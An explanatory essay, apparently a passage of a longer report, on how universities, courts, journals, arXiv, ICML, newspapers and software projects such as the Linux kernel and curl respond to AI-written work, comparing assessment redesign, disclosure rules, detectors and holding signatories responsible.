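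Some students used AI because they were short of time or thought it was the surest way to a good grade, even when they doubted that it helped them learn. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a blog post by senior staff at the two organisations, adds that many students were frustrated that their universities seemed unable to tell human work from AI work. Honest students have less reason to work hard on an essay if a classmate can get the same mark with a chatbot.

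The research consisted mostly of roundtables, workshops and interviews, so it is better evidence of what the problems are than of how common they are. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, found its conclusions fairly obvious and wanted more on how to carry them out, given how little money universities have. But the conclusions carry weight because they come from the regulator, which says that secure assessments, which prevent students from using AI, will often be the most effective kind. EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) notes that the regulator can impose sanctions on institutions whose assessments don't meet its requirements.

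Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) concludes that the gap between handing in work and understanding it is older than AI, and that the design of assessments is widening it. If so, a perfectly enforced ban on AI would still leave some students with good marks for work they barely understand.

### Changing the rules or changing the task

A university can tell students how they may use AI, or change the assessment so that it matters less whether they obey. The AI Assessment Scale takes the first approach. Corbin and colleagues, whom Bassett's team quotes, object that such schemes try to secure compliance "through language alone". A lecturer who allows AI for planning but not for drafting can't see where a student's planning stopped. Even an honest student may not know which level of the scale applies if a chatbot produces detailed notes and the student turns them into paragraphs with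 a few changes. The scale's creators accept that it can't stop students from going beyond the permitted level.

Moving the same task into a supervised room limits what students can do, so the lecturer doesn't have to work out afterwards whether they followed the instructions. A time limit and a rule against AI are not enough without supervision. Yang's exam had both, but he took it unsupervised on another continent.

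Rules are still worth having when nobody can check whether students follow them. Most of the AI users in the Edinburgh Napier survey said they would obey a ban. Clear rules help those students and give a panel something to apply when a student admits to breaking them. But asking students to write unaided doesn't give a university enough evidence to certify that they can.

The University of Sydney is known for a "two-lane" model that combines secure assessments with coursework in which students may use AI. The University of Bath has adopted a version of it. Fleming and Harrison-Graves explain that every assessment at Bath must either take place in a closed, AI-free environment or be designed on the assumption that students will use AI. This excludes unsupervised work with an AI ban, which produces most of the disputes about detectors.

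Ana could use a chatbot to improve the English in her coursework without having to prove anything, and then show in a supervised exam that she understands the subject. Ben could generate his coursework, but he would still have to pass the exam without help. This approach works only if the secure assessments test the skills that matter and students can't use high coursework marks to make up for failing them. Fleming and Harrison-Graves say it has made Bath's assessments more resilient to AI, but they give no figures, and more resilient assessments don't necessarily mean students learn more.

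A two-hour supervised exam can't test whether someone can research a question for six weeks and revise their argument when the evidence goes against it. Some students also lose more than others when AI is unavailable. Bassett and colleagues point out that many neurodivergent students understand the material but find it hard to express in writing, and that for some of them AI is comparable to a screen reader or voice-to-text software. A university could allow these students approved support in a supervised exam, but it would have to decide which kinds of help would still let the exam test the intended skill.

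A lecturer can also ask students to explain their coursework aloud after they submit it. This should distinguish Ana from Ben if Ben never read his essay closely. He might pass if he studied the chatbot's argument until he could defend it. He would have learned something by doing that, but not how to build an argument himself.

Bassett and colleagues distinguish between asking such questions as part of an assessment and asking them in an investigation. If the oral explanation is part of the assessment, a student who refuses to give it can fail without anyone having to prove that they cheated. Bassett and colleagues argue that once the university is investigating misconduct, the student should have a right to silence. Routine questioning also removes the stigma of being singled out by a detector, because everyone has to answer.

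Oral exams take a lot of staff time. If two examiners spend 15 minutes with each of 300 students, a single assignment takes 150 hours of staff time. A five-minute conversation with one examiner would reduce that to 25 hours, but leaves students little time to recover from nerves or a misunderstood question. Goldbach objects that oral exams favour people who think fast and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. Disability can add to the disadvantage. The autistic student in the first ombudsman case also had anxiety and depression and had recently been bereaved, and so felt unable to attend the disciplinary panel.

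Goldbach, who sells software for documenting the writing process, recommends that universities assess drafts along with the final essay. Drafts show how a student's argument developed, and a lecturer can comment on them while there is still time to improve it, which is good teaching even if nobody is cheating. Goldbach also claims that paraphrasing tools can't fake this history. He may be right about those tools, but Bassett and colleagues point out that AI agents can now draft and revise a document step by step, leaving a record that may look just like a person's. Drafts are therefore more useful for helping students learn than for proving who wrote the essay.

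Bassett and colleagues also worry that students will write more timidly if they expect someone to inspect every false start. Asking students to submit two or three drafts of their choice would be less intrusive than recording every keystroke, but drafts are also easier to fake.

All of these alternatives cost more than collecting essays online. In a comment on Aformeziem's article, Charles Knight calls take-home work "the massproduced hamburger of assessment" and argues that universities avoid replacing it because of the expense. Aformeziem accepts that the alternatives take more staff time, and says 43% of English universities are forecasting deficits. But misconduct cases also take staff time, and relying on detectors risks losing the trust of international students, who make up 24% of students in British higher education and whose fees many universities depend on.

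A university can know what its graduates can do without supervising every assessment. In a degree course with 30 assessments, for example, the university could supervise the eight or ten that cover essential skills and let students use AI in the rest. Staff would then spend their limited time examining those skills properly, and would no longer need to investigate an unsupervised essay because of a high Turnitin score.

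## Publishing, peer review, courts and code: holding the signatory responsible

A university needs to know whether Ben wrote his essay, because his degree is supposed to show what he can do, but courts, journals and software projects mostly need to know whether the work is sound. They can let people use AI and hold whoever signs the work responsible for errors, fabrications and broken promises. This applies the responsibility test, much as the EU does when it exempts a published text from labelling because an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it.

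Holding the signatory responsible works best where anyone can check the work itself, for example by looking up a cited reference. It works less well where the signatory promised something about the process, such as not using AI, because the finished text may not show that the promise was broken.

### Invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research, and it supplied court decisions that did not exist. A colleague signed the filing that cited these decisions without reading them. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made reasonable enquiries, so the colleague was responsible despite having had no part in the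 ChatGPT research.

In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered the conduct of a barrister who had cited five non-existent cases and denied using AI. The judges reasoned that the barrister had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it, and that both would be contempt of court. They referred the barrister to the profession's regulator without having to decide which had happened.

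Neither court needed an AI detector, because anyone can look up a citation, and the other side's lawyers can confirm that the source doesn't exist. It doesn't matter whether a chatbot or a person invented the case. Permission to use AI for something else, such as correcting grammar, doesn't excuse citing a source that doesn't exist. The author still needs a chance to reply, because a search can miss a real source if a name is misspelt or the journal is obscure. A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it.

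arXiv applies the same principle to preprints. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an AI system's output. 404 Media quotes his reason, that in such a case "we can't trust anything in the paper". His examples included invented references and comments that a chatbot had addressed to the author. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, adds placeholder data that nobody replaced with real results, and points out that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

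According to Tay, banned authors would afterwards have to get every paper through peer review before posting it. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and only some must submit peer-reviewed work first, typically three papers. arXiv usually holds every co-author who agreed to be listed responsible. If a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and discipline whoever posted it.

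Ana could have a chatbot polish a paper for arXiv without risking suspension, as long as her references are real and she reports any significant use of AI. Ben could have a chatbot write his paper and also avoid suspension, if he then checked every reference. arXiv would consider his responsibility for the references met, but he would still need to tell readers that he used AI.

### What journals ask authors to declare

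Journals hold authors responsible for accuracy too, but most also want AI use disclosed. Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* makes humans responsible for checking anything AI helped to produce. It also asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose AI use at any stage, including editing, and to say which tool they used and why.

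Other publishers treat language editing differently. The entries for *Science* and Nature Portfolio come from *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship* (2026), which compares publishers' rules. The entry for IOP Publishing comes from Physics World, a magazine IOP Publishing owns.

| Journals | Must authors declare AI language editing? |
|---|---|
| Following ICMJE | Yes, with the tool and its purpose |
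| JAMA Network | Yes, authors answer a question about AI used to create or edit the manuscript |
| *Science* | Apparently yes, since the disclosure rule lists no exception for editing and asks for the exact prompt |
| Nature Portfolio | No, if AI only helped with copy-editing |
| IOP Publishing | Encouraged for AI used in research or drafting |

Ana would therefore have to declare that AI corrected her grammar to a journal that follows ICMJE, but probably not to one in the Nature Portfolio. An author whose paper is rejected by a Nature Portfolio journal can break the disclosure rule by submitting it unchanged to a journal that follows ICMJE.

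Few authors declare that they used AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) examined 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, and half of those declarations were for language and editing. The monthly share rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters that put the figure between 3.3% and 5.7% for JAMA Network and BMJ journals.

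The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) compared authors' disclosures of AI use with the results of a detector for AI-generated text. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, analysed 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector, Pangram, flagged 23% of the 2024 abstracts, but only 40 of the 18,467 from before ChatGPT's release. By the first half of 2025 it was flagging 36% of manuscripts. According to a Nature report quoted in Price's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025), fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the AACR required it.

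These figures are good evidence that authors ignore disclosure rules, but not that they had chatbots write their papers. Evanko and Di Natale couldn't separate generated text from translated or edited text, so a flag doesn't show which of the AACR's disclosure rules applied. AACR (2025) asks for a one-sentence disclosure in a conference abstract if AI produced new text. For full papers, Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* reports that new AI text needs a detailed description, while a separate provision covers AI revision or translation of the authors' own words.

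He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, compared AI use across 5,114 journals and found no significant difference between those with an AI policy and those without. That alone isn't much of a failure, since most of the policies ask for disclosure and don't try to discourage AI use. The stronger criticism is that the policies rarely lead to disclosure. Times Higher Education reports that only about one in 40 of the papers suspected of using AI included a disclosure, although the disclosed share of all papers had risen to 0.43% by early 2025.

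Authors lose trust when they admit using AI, so a disclosure rule that nobody checks will probably keep failing. But an editor can hold an author responsible for an invented reference without a disclosure, so that part of the policy can still work when authors don't disclose.

### Newspapers with no rule to break

Newspapers rarely disclose AI use either. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% mixed. The researchers, some of whom worked for Pangram's developer, then read 200 flagged articles from different newspapers and found only seven that disclosed any AI use.

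Of those 200 newspapers, 186 had no AI policy that the researchers could find, 12 had one that allowed AI use, and 2 had one that prohibited it. Readers may feel misled, but it is hard to hold a reporter to a rule that the newspaper never published. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers state which AI uses need disclosure, which don't, and which are forbidden, and that outside contributors sign a statement about AI when they submit. Contributors are an obvious place to start, because in the summer of 2025 Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in three leading national papers, compared with 0.7% of their other articles.

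The study also gives a reason to check facts instead of looking for AI. The researchers examined 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human, and found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. If those rates hold generally, 1,000 typical articles would include about 21 faulty ones labelled AI-generated and about 45 labelled human, leaving aside the mixed ones. An editor who checked only articles labelled AI-generated would miss about two thirds of the faulty ones. The label is still useful for deciding what to check first, because articles labelled AI-generated are about eight times as likely to be faulty as those labelled human.

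A byline is worth little unless it names a real person. Russell and colleagues found one outlet whose articles all appeared to be AI-generated, under the names of invented reporters. Even a real reporter may put their name to AI text without knowing it. Pangram labelled one article human but labelled a quotation in it AI, probably because the person quoted had sent the reporter chatbot text.

### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

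Peer review depends on a promise about how the review is produced, because an editor asks a particular expert for a judgement. ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, allowed reviewers to use AI but required them to disclose it and answer for the output. Pangram Labs estimated that AI had fully generated 21% of the conference's reviews. Even if that estimate is accurate, it doesn't show how many reviewers broke a rule, because disclosed use was allowed. ICLR also said it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it, but to enforce that rule, the organisers still have to detect extensive use.

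Researchers disagreed about AI in reviewing, so the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered two policies in 2026. Policy A prohibited AI, and Policy B let reviewers use it to understand a paper and polish a review. Policy B still left the judgement to the reviewer. According to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, an account by someone who oversaw reviews, reviewers under Policy B could not ask AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses or for an outline of the review.

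Reviewers said which policy they preferred, and authors could insist on Policy A for their papers. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. The organisers then hid text in the submitted papers that could leave a recognisable trace in a review if someone gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted in its answer. They didn't use ordinary AI detectors, and a person checked every match.

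*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that 506 people wrote 795 reviews that broke Policy A, about 1% of all the conference's reviews. The rate among reviewers bound by Policy A must have been higher, because the total includes reviews written under Policy B. The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions.

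The prior agreement made violations easier to establish. Under Policy A, nobody had to decide whether a chatbot had polished a review or written it, because both broke the rule. Reviewers had also accepted the policy in advance, so they could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood what was allowed. Under Policy B, the same trace would have been more ambiguous, because a reviewer might have asked a chatbot to explain the paper and then polish a review in the same conversation.

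Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and some of the reviews may have been good. They found that these reviewers had done what they had agreed not to do, which is a narrower claim than that a review is worthless and much easier to prove.

The penalty is more debatable than the finding. ICML says it required one nominated reviewer per paper so that authors would review in return for the reviews they received. If that reviewer broke Policy A, all the co-authors lost their place at the conference. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that this could happen, regardless of the paper's merit. Collective penalties give co-authors a reason to choose their nominee carefully, but a doctoral student has little influence over how a senior colleague writes reviews.

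### Signing for code

Since long before chatbots, contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have added a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under its licence. The kernel's guidance on coding assistants allows only humans to add that line. Whoever submits AI-written code must review it and take full responsibility for it, and should add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model. Basic tools such as text editors need no tag.

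Some other projects refuse AI code even if a contributor is willing to sign for it. QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, decided in 2025 to decline contributions believed to contain AI code, because the copyright status of a model's output was too unclear for a contributor to certify. Gentoo, a version of Linux, had banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024, citing quality and ethics as well as copyright. The difficulty of detecting AI in short pieces of code suggests that such bans are hard to enforce against a careful contributor. The kernel's tag is also voluntary in practice, but a contributor who leaves it out is still responsible for the bugs.

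Code suits this approach because reviewers can run it. A function that gives the wrong answer fails its test, regardless of who wrote it. But tests don't cover everything, and someone still has to judge whether the code is secure and whether others can maintain it. Judging this takes more effort when the contributor is unknown, and newcomers seem to rely on AI most. Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 41% of the code from Americans who had just joined GitHub, compared with 28% for the most experienced users.

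In 2025, only about one in twenty security reports submitted about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four of curl's developers half an hour or more to check, so they spent at least 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability. In January 2026 they stopped paying rewards for reports to remove the incentive to send in unchecked ones, which meant that honest researchers lost the rewards too.

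### When there is too much to check

The same imbalance threatens arXiv, which received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). Dietterich said that a small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time, which could delay others' papers by days or weeks.

Invented references are easy to check one at a time, but hard to check at this scale. Suppose 5 of a paper's 40 references are invented. A moderator who looks up 5 at random has about a 51% chance of finding at least one fake. If only one is invented, the chance is 12.5%. At two minutes per reference, looking up 5 in each of 42,000 papers a month would take 7,000 hours. Software can look up every reference, but databases are incomplete. If they lacked 1% of real references, the software would wrongly flag about 16,800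 a month, and a person would have to examine each one before suspending anybody.

arXiv does use software to pick out suspect papers, and readers can report those it misses. Research integrity experts welcomed the suspensions but doubted that arXiv could police them at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the difficulty is less a lack of tools than the work of testing and installing them, since they soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt.

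In October 2026 arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month and three active submissions at a time. The limit is easy to apply because it requires no judgement about AI or quality, but it restricts a careful author with three good papers as much as someone posting machine-written ones. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) found that arXiv still received 42,000 papers that month. One month is too short to judge the limit, but a per-author limit can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting.

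### Deception without mistakes

Even unlimited checking would miss competent deception. Suppose a reviewer has a chatbot write a review, corrects its one mistake and signs it. The editor receives an accurate report and has nothing to investigate, though the reviewer never formed the opinion the editor asked for. Evanko and Di Natale found that reviews with AI text got only slightly lower ratings, so editors can't reliably spot such reviews by their poor quality. Agarwal and colleagues admit that their method was easy to get around and may have caught only some of the most careless cases.

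Using AI in peer review can also cause harm even when the review is flawless. ICMJE warns that uploading an unpublished manuscript to an AI system can breach the authors' confidentiality. The authors may never learn of the breach.

Explicit bans don't necessarily change behaviour for long. The AACR prohibited generative AI in peer review in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections of AI text in reviews then fell by more than 50%, although the counts they give, 46 and 34, are a fall of 26%. Detections soon began rising again, and Pangram flagged 4.8% of the 2024 reviews. The ban gave the AACR grounds to act against a reviewer, but only if it could prove that the reviewer had used AI.

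As AI systems make fewer obvious mistakes, checks for invented references will probably catch a smaller share of the people who don't do their own work. Fewer invented references would help a reader who only needs the references to be real, but an editor who needs a particular person's judgement would lose one of the few clues to whether that person did the work.

### Writers flagged without an agreed rule

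Many editors and clients still start by running the text through a detector. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied by email that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote it all herself. The client paid for the sample but hired someone else. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags, but the client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit.

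Ghostwriting clients expect to sign words someone else wrote, so the client wasn't objecting to that. She may have wanted original prose, a human collaborator, or protection from readers who use detectors themselves. Each would call for a different rule, and a writer who knew the rule beforehand could have kept drafts or declined the work. A detector result alone gave McGraw no specific objection to answer.

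Monthly submissions to the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* rose from about 1,100 in 2021 to more than 2,000 by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily stopped accepting them. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with AI detectors, but thinks they could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation."

This is sensible for a magazine, which can turn down a story without proving anything about its author. It spares writers a public accusation and editors an argument. But a writer wrongly flagged by a detector may then receive only an ordinary rejection, with no way of knowing there was anything to dispute. McGraw, who did find out, now avoids certain words and em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas she would once have used, hoping the inconsistency will make her prose look human.
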